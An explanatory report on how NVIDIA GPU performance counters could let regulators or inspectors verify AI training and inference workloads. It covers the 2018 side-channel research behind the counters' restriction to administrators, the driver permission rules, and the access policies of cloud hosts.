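# Access to GPU performance counters and the third-party verification of AI workloads

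## What are GPU performance counters, and what would a verifier use them for?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first sold GPUs for drawing images. Developers now use them to train and run AI models, in data centres that hold tens of thousands of them. A performance counter is a register inside the chip that counts hardware events, such as the clock cycles in which a given unit was active. Engineers read the counters to learn why a program runs slowly. Researchers on AI governance have suggested that a third party, such as a regulator or a treaty inspectorate, could also use them to check what a company or a state claims to be doing with its machines.

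Most published work on using GPU performance counters for verification concerns NVIDIA hardware. Since 2019, NVIDIA's drivers have reserved most of the counters for administrators by default, so whether a third party can read them depends a good deal on who runs the machine.

### The parts of the chip

The CPU sends work to the GPU as kernels, small programs that many threads run at once. The threads run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* describes as the chip's core processing units. An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, has 108 SMs. Each SM contains several kinds of arithmetic unit. The most important here is the tensor core, which multiplies matrices and does most of the arithmetic of modern AI models.

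A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, take up far too much space to fit inside the SMs, so they are stored in the GPU's main memory, its DRAM, and the SMs fetch them through caches. PCIe connects the GPU to the CPU and the rest of the server, and NVLink, which is much faster, connects it to other GPUs, normally within one server or rack.

NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a documentation page for the company's fleet-monitoring software, defines a metric for each of these parts.

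| Part | What the metric reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SMs | Share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads resident, averaged over all SMs | Threads that are only waiting for memory count as active |
| Tensor cores | Share of cycles in which the matrix units were active | 20% can mean a fifth of the SMs at full load, or all of them at full load for a fifth of the time |
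| DRAM | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from memory | The practical ceiling is about 80%, not 100% |
| NVLink | Bytes per second sent and received, without protocol headers | A steady stream and a short burst give the same average |
| PCIe | Bytes per second sent and received, with protocol headers | As for NVLink |

These metrics contain no weights, training data or code. They record how hard each part of the GPU worked, so a verifier has to infer what the work was for, which is easier with several metrics than with one. NVIDIA ships a small program that puts a known load on a GPU so that operators can check their readings. In NVIDIA's example, the program drives an A100 to about 253 trillion half-precision operations per second, with the tensor metric at about 93% and the DRAM metric at zero. A large language model could not produce that pair of readings, because its weights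 have to be read from memory.

### Three ways to read a GPU

The simplest way to get these readings is through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which the command-line tool nvidia-smi uses. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists the readings available, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use and utilisation. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines utilisation as the share of the past sample period, which lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, in which at least one kernel was running. A kernel that occupies only one of 108 SMs can therefore produce the same 100% reading as one that fills the chip. Reading NVML adds almost no overhead, though. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled nine NVML signals once a second and report no measurable overhead on the monitored job.

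The metrics in the table above come from Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which is fleet-monitoring software. It reports averages of hardware counters once a second by default and ten times a second at most, at what NVIDIA calls low overhead. It does not attribute values to particular kernels. The hardware also limits which counters DCGM can read together. On the V100, an older data-centre GPU, it cannot read SM activity and tensor activity at the same time, so it alternates between them and estimates both. Developer tools need the same counter hardware, so engineers normally pause DCGM before using them. During the pause, profiling metrics are missing for every GPU monitored by that copy of DCGM. Routine debugging therefore leaves the same gap in a verifier's record as concealment would.

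Nsight Compute, the developer tool, collects much more detailed data. It inserts its own libraries into the application, intercepts each kernel launch and collects counts for that kernel alone. The GPU can record only a limited number of counters at a time, so for each further batch the tool restores the memory that the kernel had overwritten and runs the kernel again. Reading a hardware counter adds very little overhead, according to NVIDIA, but rerunning the kernel adds a lot, and so do metrics that require the tool to patch extra instructions into the kernel. Kernels that wait for answers from the CPU while they run typically hang when profiled this way. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for WAVE, a monitoring system by Xu and colleagues (2026) that reads 24 such counters per kernel, which means a job would take between 13 and 54 times as long. That is too slow for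 an entire months-long training job, but a verifier might profile a few minutes of one.

The division between NVML and DCGM is less clear on Hopper GPUs (the H100) and later, where NVML offers its own counter-based metrics, called GPM, including tensor, memory and NVLink activity. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, tested them for four weeks on 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University. A program takes two samples at least 100 milliseconds apart, and NVML computes the average between them. Because the counters run continuously, the average includes any spikes between samples. GPM's SM utilisation correlated with power draw at 0.95, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary utilisation figure from nvidia-smi. The readings can still mislead because they count cycles, and the length of a cycle changes with the clock speed. Before the team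 corrected for this, two SM metrics differed from Nsight Compute's values by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points; afterwards they differed by about 2 and 1.

NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*, the current list of these metrics, also has entries for running totals since the last reboot, such as the cycles in which the tensor cores were active and the bytes that crossed each NVLink connection. Two readings a month apart would give a verifier the month's total without any monitoring in between, provided nobody rebooted the machine. But Wassermann and colleagues state that a program cannot retrieve the raw counter values directly, so it would be wise to test whether a given driver and GPU deliver the totals.

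### Why training and inference should leave different traces

Inference means using a finished model. In a forward pass, the input passes through the network's layers, each of which multiplies it by a set of weights, and the last layer produces the output. Training starts with the same forward pass, then compares the output with the desired one. A backward pass calculates the gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The program adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with new data, thousands or millions of times.

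Rahman and Tajdari estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a training step takes roughly three times as much as inference on the same input. They treat this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload cannot remove. The ratio alone is not enough to distinguish training from inference, because a verifier normally doesn't know how many inputs the machine has processed. A GPU that answers many users at once can keep its tensor cores as busy as one that is training a model.

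The better clues come from how the parts work together. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split the weights into shards, one per chip, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes. During training, many GPUs compute each update together and have to exchange gradients before they can apply it, so traffic on the links between them should rise and fall with the training steps. Inference has no gradients to exchange, and Shavit notes that it needs far less bandwidth between chips. Generating text for only a few simultaneous requests also characteristically keeps the memory busy while the tensor cores are mostly idle, because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and has to read its weights from DRAM for each.

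*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) predicted that the largest training runs in 2024 would use tens of thousands of accelerators at fairly constant utilisation, with regular patterns of communication within and between servers and little traffic to or from the internet. Reinforcement learning makes this pattern less distinct, because the model spends much of its training time generating text, which uses only forward passes.

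### What a verifier would ask

A verifier's most basic question is whether a machine is training a model at all. Shavit's proposal shows why this matters, though it does not rely on performance counters. In his scheme, the chip's firmware copies the weights in memory at random moments and keeps a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each copy. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. Inspectors later pick chips at random and check that the declared run would have produced the fingerprints they find. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end.

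But the same chips also run climate models and other scientific work that the rules would not cover. Shavit finds no straightforward way to tell such work from neural network training, and concludes that some fraction of chips must stay exempt from the logging until someone finds one. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the owner agrees to have monitored. If counters could reliably show whether a chip is being used for training, they would close much of that gap, which is probably the strongest reason for a verifier to care about them.

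Next comes the amount of computation. Laws have used it as a threshold: a United States executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, obliged developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues call the estimation of this quantity compute accounting and distinguish two methods. The theoretical method needs only billing records:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak rate per chip × time × assumed utilisation

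The empirical method replaces the assumed utilisation with a measured one, and its named data sources include performance counters, memory traffic and traffic between chips. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. At the peak rate that Shavit uses, 10^15 operations per second, the customer could have performed at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations. A run would have crossed the 10^26 threshold only if average utilisation exceeded 32%, which an invoice doesn't show. A tensor-core counter provides most of the missing information, but the verifier would still need the clock speed and the number format, because the number of operations per active cycle varies with the format.

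The theoretical method's result also depends on the peak rate assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak rate of about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second. With Shavit's higher rate, the same run would need about 38,000 chips. Even a perfect measurement gives only an upper bound for any one job, since some of the operations may belong to other work. A total alone would also not reveal a developer who divides a run among several cloud companies, keeping each part below the threshold, so Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the rate of computation as well.

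A verifier may also want to check whether a workload matches what a customer declared. Heim and colleagues sketch a routine in which a cloud provider collects declarations from customers with very large clusters, runs an automatic classifier over technical data from the machines, and reviews doubtful cases by hand. Counters can support or contradict a declaration such as "inference only, at half load", but they cannot show which dataset a developer used or whether a safety test took place. The verifier needs some view of the code and data to check those.

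*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole framework on declarations, with rival states in mind. Verifiers would need to confirm that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Readings from known machines provide no evidence about hidden data centres, but for known ones the paper proposes adding up the computation and checking whether the declared work accounts for nearly all of it. Signs of a violation would include declared jobs that run unnecessarily slowly, chips that draw more power than the declared work needs, or a physical signature that does not match that work. The paper prefers to use external sensors such as power meters for these checks, so its plan needs the kind of quantity that a performance counter records but does not assume that anyone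 will read the counter.

### Where the verifier stands

"Access to counters" means something different depending on the verifier's position, and the proposals assume different ones.

An auditor might be a tenant with an account on the machine and its own monitoring software. It can then read whatever the driver makes available to ordinary users, but must ask the host (whoever owns or administers the machine) for anything more. This arrangement lets the auditor choose what to measure and when, although its software still runs on a system that someone else controls.

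Alternatively, the host takes the readings and passes them on. Heim and colleagues describe this arrangement, with cloud companies as intermediaries between developers and the state. The host already has administrator rights, so the verifier's access depends on contracts, reporting duties and what the host chooses to record. Six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 suggested that they often collect such data anyway to improve their services. The arrangement makes most sense when the host has no stake in the customer's claims. A developer that owns its data centre is both the host and the party being verified. Rahman and Tajdari accept that in this case their method works only if a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into the chip or its firmware, prevents the owner from switching off the readings or feeding in false ones.

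A verifier who trusts neither the machine nor its owner can take measurements from outside the machine, using power meters, temperature or electromagnetic sensors, or taps on the network cables. This requires entry to the building and permission to attach devices, but the driver's restrictions no longer matter. Baker and colleagues point out that external measurements leave the verifier to infer what the chips were doing, which allows imprecision and evasion, whereas functions inside the chip can report on it directly. They nevertheless doubt that the security features of current AI chips could withstand a determined state, and fixing a hardware flaw might mean replacing millions of chips.

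## Why does reading them require administrator rights?

Before 2019, ordinary users could read the performance counters of an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA restricted access to administrators after four researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that one program could use the counters to spy on another. The restriction protects people who share a machine from each other, but it applies regardless of purpose, so a verifier also needs administrator rights to monitor a developer's workload.

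### What the researchers could infer

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, assumed a spy program that runs on the victim's machine with no special rights. It might be a malicious app that the user has installed on a desktop, or another customer's program on the same GPU in a data centre. The team tested a graphics program spying on another graphics program, such as a web browser; a computing program spying on another computing program; and a computing program spying on a browser.

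The GPU already showed each program only the counts for its own kernels, but this did not protect the victim, because two programs on one chip compete for the same caches, memory and arithmetic units. When the victim loads data into a shared cache, it may push out the spy's data. The spy then has to fetch that data again, which raises its own count of cache misses. By recording this count repeatedly while the victim runs, the spy can roughly infer what the victim is doing.

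The team also used the amount of free memory on the GPU, a signal that any program could query and that does not come from the performance counters. For both signals, it recorded traces of known activity, trained standard classifiers on some of the traces and tested the classifiers on the rest.

| What the spy inferred | What it read | Best precision |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 200 popular websites the victim opened | Free memory | 90.4% |
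| What the victim did on two websites, such as signing in or opening an account | Free memory | 94.8% |
| Which of 200 popular websites the victim opened | Performance counters | 93.0% |
| The size of a neural network's input layer | Performance counters | 88.6% |

Precision is the share of a classifier's identifications that were correct. Random guessing among 200 websites would be right 0.5% of the time, so the signals are strong. The counters also stayed more precise under realistic conditions. At the time, Chrome did not use the GPU to turn pages into pixels by default, but the team turned this on for its main tests. With the default settings, precision fell to 59% for free memory but only to about 91% for the counters.

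The attack on typing relied on changes in free GPU memory, not on the counters. Each keystroke on Facebook's sign-in page made the browser send the password box to the GPU again, which changed the amount of free memory. By timing these changes, the spy could count the characters and measure the intervals between keystrokes with an error of about 6 milliseconds. The team did not recover any passwords this way, but earlier research had shown that such intervals carry information about which keys someone pressed.

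The result on neural networks matters most to AI companies. The spy recovered one number, the size of the input layer, from a small training program in a public benchmark collection. The team varied that size between 64 and 65,536 neurons, recorded ten samples for each size, and had the classifier pick the size from the spy's counters. The classifier had already seen all the sizes it had to choose from. UC Riverside's announcement (2018) described the research more broadly, as extracting a victim's secret network structure. The experiment is good evidence that the counters leak information, but it doesn't show that anyone could copy a modern language model through them.

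All of these attacks also require the spy and the victim to use the same GPU at the same time, or to take very short turns on it. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service allows this for compute work by letting kernels from different programs run side by side. A developer training a large model normally has each GPU to itself, so no one else's program is on the chip to spy on it. The 2018 attack is therefore least relevant on the machines a verifier would care about most, although a later attack, NVBleed, works across the NVLink connections between GPUs.

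Naghibijouybari and colleagues proposed making the readings less informative rather than closing the counters, because developers need the counters to tune their programs. They tested two ways of doing this on the memory query, with 50 websites. Limiting how often a program could query memory was not very effective, since the classifier still reached about 40% precision under a severe limit. Rounding the result to the nearest 8 megabytes reduced precision to about 7%. Combining a rate limit with rounding to 4 megabytes reduced it to almost 4%, compared with 2% for random guessing. The team expected similar measures to work for performance counters but did not test them there.

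NVIDIA instead let administrators decide who may read the counters, which was unfortunate for verifiers. Blurring the readings for everyone might have preserved much of what a verifier needs, since a training run lasts for months and a web page loads in seconds. The restriction covers DCGM's coarse averages as well as the detailed counts for each kernel. It also doesn't close every channel the team used, because users without administrator rights can still read how much memory is in use.

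### One flaw, two severity scores

NVIDIA (2018) responded with a notice on 9 November, about three weeks after the team presented its paper. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6260 in the catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA describes it as a side channel in the performance counters that may expose data that an application processes on the GPU. The company stresses that an attacker needs local access to the machine and cannot exploit the flaw over a network.

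NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 2.2 out of 10, or low. The US National Vulnerability Database scores it 5.5, or medium, although its entry, NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* (2018), repeats NVIDIA's description almost word for word. Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) reproduces the 5.5 score.

Both scores come from the same formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines ratings on eight points. The two assessments agree on five of them. They agree, for instance, that the attacker needs an ordinary account on the machine and cannot alter data or bring the system down. They differ on the other three:

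| Question | NVIDIA | US database |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is the attack? | Hard | Easy |
| Does someone other than the attacker have to do something? | Yes | No |
| How much confidential information can leak? | A little | A lot |

Most of the difference comes from the last row, confidentiality. If NVIDIA had changed only that answer, the formula would have given 4.4, twice the original score. The paper's evidence seems to favor NVIDIA's answer, because the counters revealed which website someone had opened or how large a layer was, but not the contents of either. NVIDIA's answer on the victim's involvement is harder to defend, since the victim only has to use the computer normally, but correcting it would raise the score only to 2.5.

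Neither number is a reliable measure of the risk at a particular data centre. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2019) warns that its risk assessment is an average over many kinds of installed systems and may not match the risk at any one of them. The risk is above average for a host that puts several customers on each GPU and below average for a developer that runs only its own jobs on its own machines. The same bulletin lists seven other driver flaws with scores from 6.5 to 8.8, so NVIDIA clearly did not regard the counters as its most urgent problem, but it still restricted access to them and the restriction has remained in place.

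The bulletin, dated 22 February 2019, also lists the corrected drivers. For most GPUs these were version 418.43 on Linux and version 419.17 on Windows. The Linux driver for Tesla, NVIDIA's data-centre line at the time, included the change starting with version 418.39. NVIDIA also corrected several older branches, so a driver numbered below 418 may still restrict the counters to administrators.

The bulletin told customers that fixing this flaw required more than installing the new driver. According to the release notes for 419.17, quoted in a forum post titled *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*, Windows users had to take extra steps to block non-administrators. On Linux, NVIDIA dates the administrator requirement to version 418.43. NVIDIA's *Chapter 9. Known Issues*, from a later edition of the Linux driver's manual, says that the driver restricts the counters to administrators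 by default, but that an administrator "can accept the security risk" and give other users access.

### How the driver decides

What happens when a program on a Linux machine asks for the counters depends on the rights of its user, on one driver setting and, with the newest drivers, on a further set of permissions. NVIDIA's current instructions amount to the following series of checks:

1. If the program runs as root, the all-powerful administrator account, or has a Linux capability called CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the driver grants the request. From driver branch R565 on, a narrower Linux capability called CAP_PERFMON is also enough.
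2. For everyone else, the driver's setting NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers decides. If its value is 0, every user has full access.
3. If the value is 1, drivers older than R610 refuse. From R610 on, the driver checks whether an administrator has given the user one of three NVIDIA capabilities, and grants whatever that capability covers.
4. If none of this applies, the program receives an error message, ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM.

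Linux capabilities are portions of root's power that an administrator can grant separately. CAP_SYS_ADMIN is the broadest and covers many unrelated tasks, such as mounting file systems. An auditor who received it to read a few counters would gain far more control over the machine than the job requires, and few hosts would agree to that. CAP_PERFMON is meant for performance monitoring, so it is a much more reasonable request. However, outside containers, it does not work in secure-execution mode, a precaution that Linux applies to programs that start with more rights than the user who launched them.

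The setting NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers is less selective. It opens the counters to every user of the machine or to none, so a host cannot use it to give an auditor access without also giving it to other tenants. Changing the setting requires either a reboot or unloading all of NVIDIA's driver modules, which works only when no program is using them. A host would therefore have to interrupt a training run to open the counters partway through.

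On Windows, an administrator makes the same choice from a menu in NVIDIA's own app.

### The new capabilities in R610

The R610 drivers add permissions that an administrator can give to one user, a group or everyone. NVIDIA calls these permissions "capabilities", but they are unrelated to Linux capabilities. UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 610.43.02 Released with HDR Output Support for Linux* (2026) dates the first Linux release of R610 to late May 2026. Data centres still on an older branch do not have these permissions.

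| NVIDIA capability | What it allows |
|---|---|
| profiler-context | Reading counters within a context, the working area that the driver sets up on the GPU for a program |
| profiler-device | Everything that profiler-context allows, and readings for the GPU as a whole |
| trace-device | Hardware tracing for the GPU as a whole, which records events as they happen instead of adding them up |

Each capability is a special file on the machine, and any account that can read the file has the capability. NVIDIA notes that the grant applies to the whole system, so an administrator cannot give an auditor profiler-device for a single GPU. However, users can profile only the GPUs they could already use. To confine an auditor to two GPUs in a server of eight, a host must therefore prevent the auditor's account from using the other six at all.

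The capability a verifier needs depends on who takes the measurements. An auditor whose software runs alongside the developer's job would need profiler-device, because the job runs in the developer's context. If the developer profiles its own job and hands over the results, profiler-context should be enough, but then the party being inspected also controls the measurements.

Profiler-context also carries a security risk on a shared GPU. The spy program of 2018 read only its own counters and inferred the victim's activity from how the two programs interfered with each other. A user with profiler-context on a shared GPU is in much the same position. If the host gives each GPU to one customer at a time, this risk disappears, and profiler-device becomes much less dangerous too. Who shares the GPU probably matters more for security than which of the two capabilities the host grants.

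The new system is more practical for verification. NVIDIA's instructions for it don't mention rebooting or unloading modules, so a host could presumably grant access during a run and withdraw it afterwards. However, other NVIDIA programs, including nvidia-smi, can undo this grant by resetting the permissions on the special files, unless an administrator marks them as fixed.

It has also become harder to find out who has access. The driver publishes the state of the old setting in a text file, as RmProfilingAdminOnly. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a help page from the cloud company Crusoe, shows the file on a machine with an H100. The value there is 1, and Nsight Compute does not even list the metrics it could collect. Before R610, that value showed whether ordinary users had access. Now it reflects only the old setting, not any capabilities that an administrator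 has granted. A customer who wants to be sure no other tenant can read the counters also has to check the permissions on the three special files.

For now, the old setting can override the new capabilities. If its value is 0, every user has full access, whatever the special files permit. NVIDIA plans to remove the setting in a future release, which would leave the capabilities as the only way to give access to users without administrative rights. Administrators who now open the counters by changing the old setting will then have to decide again who gets access, and they will be able to grant it to individual users.

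### Monitoring services and containers

DCGM works through a background service called nv-hostengine. Other programs on the machine get metrics from this service rather than directly from the GPU. The driver checks the rights of the program that opens the counters, so it is the service that needs permission. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to start it as root.

This arrangement is useful for verification because the host can run one privileged service and pass only DCGM's averages to an auditor, who needs no rights over the driver. Those averages are much less useful to a spy than Nsight Compute's detailed counts. The R610 capabilities ought to let the service run with fewer rights than root, but NVIDIA's instructions for DCGM still require superuser privileges.

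Nsight Compute has no such intermediary. It works inside the program under study, so that program must run with sufficient rights. According to NVIDIA's table of the tool's behaviour, which covers two versions from 2019, a user without administrator rights gets an error message and no measurements where the restriction is on. The tool does not fall back on a smaller set of harmless counters, so an auditor without permission cannot get even a less detailed profile.

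Much of the work in AI data centres runs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from the rest of the machine, but it shares the host's operating-system kernel and GPU driver. A tenant who is root inside a container may still have only an ordinary user's access to the driver. According to NVIDIA, either the host must enable access to the counters for the whole machine, or an administrator must start the container with the flag --cap-add=SYS_ADMIN.

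The flag gives the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broad capability described above. This removes much of the container's isolation, so a host has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to GPU side channels. The R610 capabilities may be a better option, because Linux can control a container's access to each special file separately. A host could then give an auditor's container access only to profiler-device. NVIDIA's instructions do not detail this procedure for containers, so a verifier should test it before relying on it.

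Different rules apply to virtual machines. When NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software divides one chip among several virtual machines, the 2019 bulletin refers administrators to the release notes for their hypervisor, the program that runs those machines. Recent GPUs also handle the counters differently in confidential-computing mode, which shields a tenant's work from the host.

### Which readings need permission

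The table below shows who can take each reading on a Linux machine with default settings. "Privileged" means the driver requires administrator rights or an administrator's permission.

| Reading | Interface | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | NVML, nvidia-smi | Any user |
| Memory in use | NVML, nvidia-smi | Any user |
| Coarse utilisation | NVML, nvidia-smi | Any user |
| PCIe traffic | NVML, nvidia-smi | Any user |
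| PCIe traffic, averaged by hardware counters | DCGM | Privileged |
| NVLink bytes | NVML, nvidia-smi | Not settled |
| NVLink bytes | DCGM | Privileged |
| Tensor-core activity | DCGM | Privileged |
| DRAM activity | DCGM | Privileged |
| All of the averages above except power and memory in use | GPM, on the H100 and later | Not settled |
| Detailed counters for each kernel | Nsight Compute | Privileged |

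The most important gap is the entry for GPM, NVML's own set of counter-based averages. GPM first appeared in October 2022, according to Wassermann and colleagues, and covers nearly everything that a verifier would otherwise have to get from DCGM. If ordinary users can read it, the 2019 restriction no longer stops tenants from reading these averages on any data-centre GPU from the H100 onwards, and matters mainly for older chips and for Nsight Compute. If GPM requires the same permission as DCGM, a verifier without privileges has no more access on the newer chips than on the older ones.

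NVIDIA does not document whether reading GPM metrics requires administrator rights, and the indirect evidence is mixed. According to NVIDIA, DCGM takes its profiling metrics from GPM on Hopper and newer GPUs. The DCGM instructions require superuser rights for profiling and make no exception for these chips, which suggests that GPM is privileged. But that requirement dates from 2019, before GPM existed, and NVIDIA may not have updated it.

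Reading GPM metrics may not require administrator rights, since nvidia-smi can display them and ordinary users often run nvidia-smi. However, some of the tool's functions may be unavailable to users without the necessary rights. Wassermann and colleagues recommend GPM for its ease of use and note that it needs no additional software. They do not mention which rights their collecting program had when it monitored the cluster in Aachen, and operators often run such programs as root.

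Anyone with an H100 could settle this in a few minutes by setting NVreg_RestrictProfilingToAdminUsers to 1, making sure that no R610 capability is in force, and requesting a GPM metric from an ordinary account. Repeating the test on several driver branches would be worthwhile because NVIDIA has changed the permission rules at least twice, in R565 and R610, since GPM appeared. Until someone publishes such results, a verification plan should not depend on unprivileged access to GPM.

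The entry for NVLink is uncertain for a related reason. Wassermann and colleagues list NVLink traffic among the readings available from both nvidia-smi and GPM, so NVML probably has some way of reporting it outside the profiling system. However, it is unclear from their list whether an ordinary user can read that figure, or whether it covers the same bytes as DCGM's metric. A verifier would want to test this too, on a machine with at least two connected GPUs and a known amount of data passing between them.

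Two readings with similar names can differ a great deal, as they do for PCIe traffic. In a demonstration by the Aachen team, nvidia-smi reported this traffic every 90 seconds, both in its ordinary columns and through GPM, while a job ran for 46 seconds. The ordinary columns never showed more than 1 unit. GPM's averages for the same period were 13 units sent and 22 received, although they appeared one interval late. The ordinary reading had evidently missed most of the traffic. So an unprivileged reading, where one exists, may be a poor substitute for the privileged one. A verifier who compares GPM output from nvidia-smi with a declared timetable also has to allow for the delay.

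GPM may also let operators continue monitoring during debugging, whereas older chips require them to pause it. The Aachen team observed no interference between GPM and either DCGM or NVIDIA's developer tools. NVIDIA says that DCGM can collect all of its metric groups at once on Hopper and newer GPUs. An engineer debugging a program on an H100 should therefore have less reason to interrupt the verifier's record if that record comes from GPM.

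### AMD

A verifier cannot assume that the same table holds for AMD's GPUs. Naghibijouybari and colleagues noted in 2018 that AMD also let programs query a GPU's free memory, through functions much like NVIDIA's, and offered performance counters on Linux and Windows. They concluded that their memory-based attacks were possible on AMD chips as well, but they confirmed the leaks by experiment only on three NVIDIA GPUs. They sent a draft of the paper to AMD's and Intel's security teams so that the companies could examine their own products.

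The permission system described here, from the 2019 setting to the R610 capabilities, is specific to NVIDIA's driver. An inspector at a data centre with both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs would need to check separately which counters AMD's driver lets ordinary users read and which it reserves for administrators. The underlying risk is the same for any manufacturer, because when two programs share a chip, one program's counts of cache misses and memory traffic will reflect what the other is doing.

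## Which hosts withhold access, and why?

Whoever administers the NVIDIA driver decides who can read the restricted counters. On a rented GPU, the administrator may be the host or the tenant, depending on the rental arrangement. Hosts can normally read every counter on the machines they administer, so those without access are mostly tenants and outside auditors. A cloud company that checks its own customers therefore faces different problems from an independent verifier, who has to persuade someone else to grant access.

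### Who administers the driver

A container uses the host's driver, so its user cannot change the driver's settings. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the host assigns it a whole physical GPU (called passthrough), the driver runs inside the virtual machine, where the tenant is the administrator. On a bare-metal server, the tenant has the entire physical machine and runs its own operating system. In a managed cluster, the operator administers all the servers, and users submit jobs to them.

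Some hosts also divide a single GPU, using NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software or its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature. MIG splits the chip into slices, each with its own share of the SMs and memory.

| Arrangement | Who administers the driver | Who can read the restricted counters |
|---|---|---|
| Container on a shared or privately owned machine | The machine's owner | The owner; tenants only if the owner opens the counters |
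| MIG slice in a container | The machine's owner | The owner; tenants only if the owner opens the counters |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | The tenant | Usually the tenant, but some providers' virtualisation blocks it |
| Virtual GPU | The host on the physical machine, the tenant inside the virtual machine | The host; the tenant only for some metrics, and only if the host allows it |
| Bare-metal server | The tenant | The tenant |
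| Managed cluster | The operator | The operator; users on the operator's conditions |

These are the usual cases. Providers that sell the same kind of rental can have quite different policies.

### Containers on other people's machines

Vast.ai is a marketplace where private owners rent out their machines. According to its undated guide *Docker Environment*, the only options renters can set when they create a container are environment variables, the hostname and network ports. They can't add the flag that would give the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so they can't read the restricted counters from it unless the owner has opened those counters for the whole machine.

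The evidence on RunPod, which also rents out containers, is weaker. In *Profiling CUDA kernels in runpod*, a community forum thread from 2024 or earlier, a customer asks how to get Nsight Compute to work. Someone replies that RunPod's containers are not privileged and that adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN would be a security risk. It isn't clear whether the person who replied worked for RunPod, and the company may have changed its practice since.

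Lium, another marketplace, gives owners a reason to open the counters. *GPU Profiling (ncu)*, its undated guide for owners, says that any machine with open counters gets a badge and appears in a search filter. Lium pays owners of certain eight-GPU servers for idle time only if they offer profiling, let customers rent part of the server, or provide a confidential virtual machine with attestation. However, *GPU profiling with ncu*, Lium's guide for renters, says that the counters are closed on most machines.

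### Virtual machines, divided GPUs and bare metal

A Vast.ai renter who needs the counters can choose a virtual machine instead of a container. *VMs*, Vast.ai's undated guide for owners, lists performance analysis with NVIDIA's Nsight tools among the uses that virtual machines support and containers do not. An older page, *Linux Virtual Machines*, specifically mentions access to hardware counters.

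Fewer machines are available as virtual machines, though. Owners don't have to offer them, and Vast.ai advises against doing so on servers with several data-centre GPUs, because its virtual machines do not yet properly support direct communication between GPUs, including over NVLink. An auditor on Vast.ai can therefore get the counters most easily on machines that are less suited to training a large model.

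Administrator rights inside a virtual machine do not always give a customer access to the counters. In *Nvidia Profiling support*, an undated thread on the forum of the cloud company Lambda, a customer asks whether Lambda will support Nsight Compute. A Lambda representative confirms that it does not work with the way the company sets up its virtual machines, and gives no date for a change. The customer reports that two competitors, Lightning and Nebius, do support profiling. In a help page last updated in March 2026, Crusoe explains how customers with administrator rights on the system they rent can open the counters themselves by changing the driver's configuration.

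Access to CPU counters differs similarly between virtual machines and bare metal at the largest clouds. According to Intel's *Targets in a Cloud Environment* (2026), the company's profiler is limited to user-mode sampling on virtual machines at Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but can run any type of analysis on their bare-metal servers. The hypervisor controls a virtual machine's access to the processor's counters and can withhold them even from the virtual machine's administrator. GPU counters on these clouds may not be restricted in the same way, because passthrough gives a virtual machine much more direct control of a GPU than it has of the CPU.

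Dividing a GPU also affects what the readings mean. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for Nsight Compute, every metric may vary if other work runs in the same MIG compute instance, the smallest slice that MIG creates, but work in other compute instances has no such effect. An auditor who profiles a MIG slice therefore needs to know that nobody else is using it. On virtual GPUs, Nsight Compute needs a licence and does not support NVLink metrics or others that describe the whole device, so even with the host's permission, an auditor could not check how much data passes between GPUs.

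### Managed clusters

Operators of managed clusters often let users profile their own jobs if the users follow certain steps. Alibaba Cloud, a large commercial example, describes these steps in *Disable specific metric collection for GPU pods* (updated September 2025), which covers a service that runs customers' containers on GPUs. By default, the company's monitoring takes exclusive use of some counters on several GPU types, including the T4, A10 and L20. Customers who want to use Nsight can temporarily turn off the conflicting part of the monitoring, starting from a terminal in their own container. This suggests that the main obstacle on these machines is competition for the counters, not a refusal to let tenants read them.

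NERSC, a research computing centre in the United States, has a similar policy. According to its undated *NVIDIA profiling tools*, users can run Nsight Compute on the Perlmutter system, but must first enter a command that pauses the centre's own DCGM monitoring. They enter another command to resume it when they finish.

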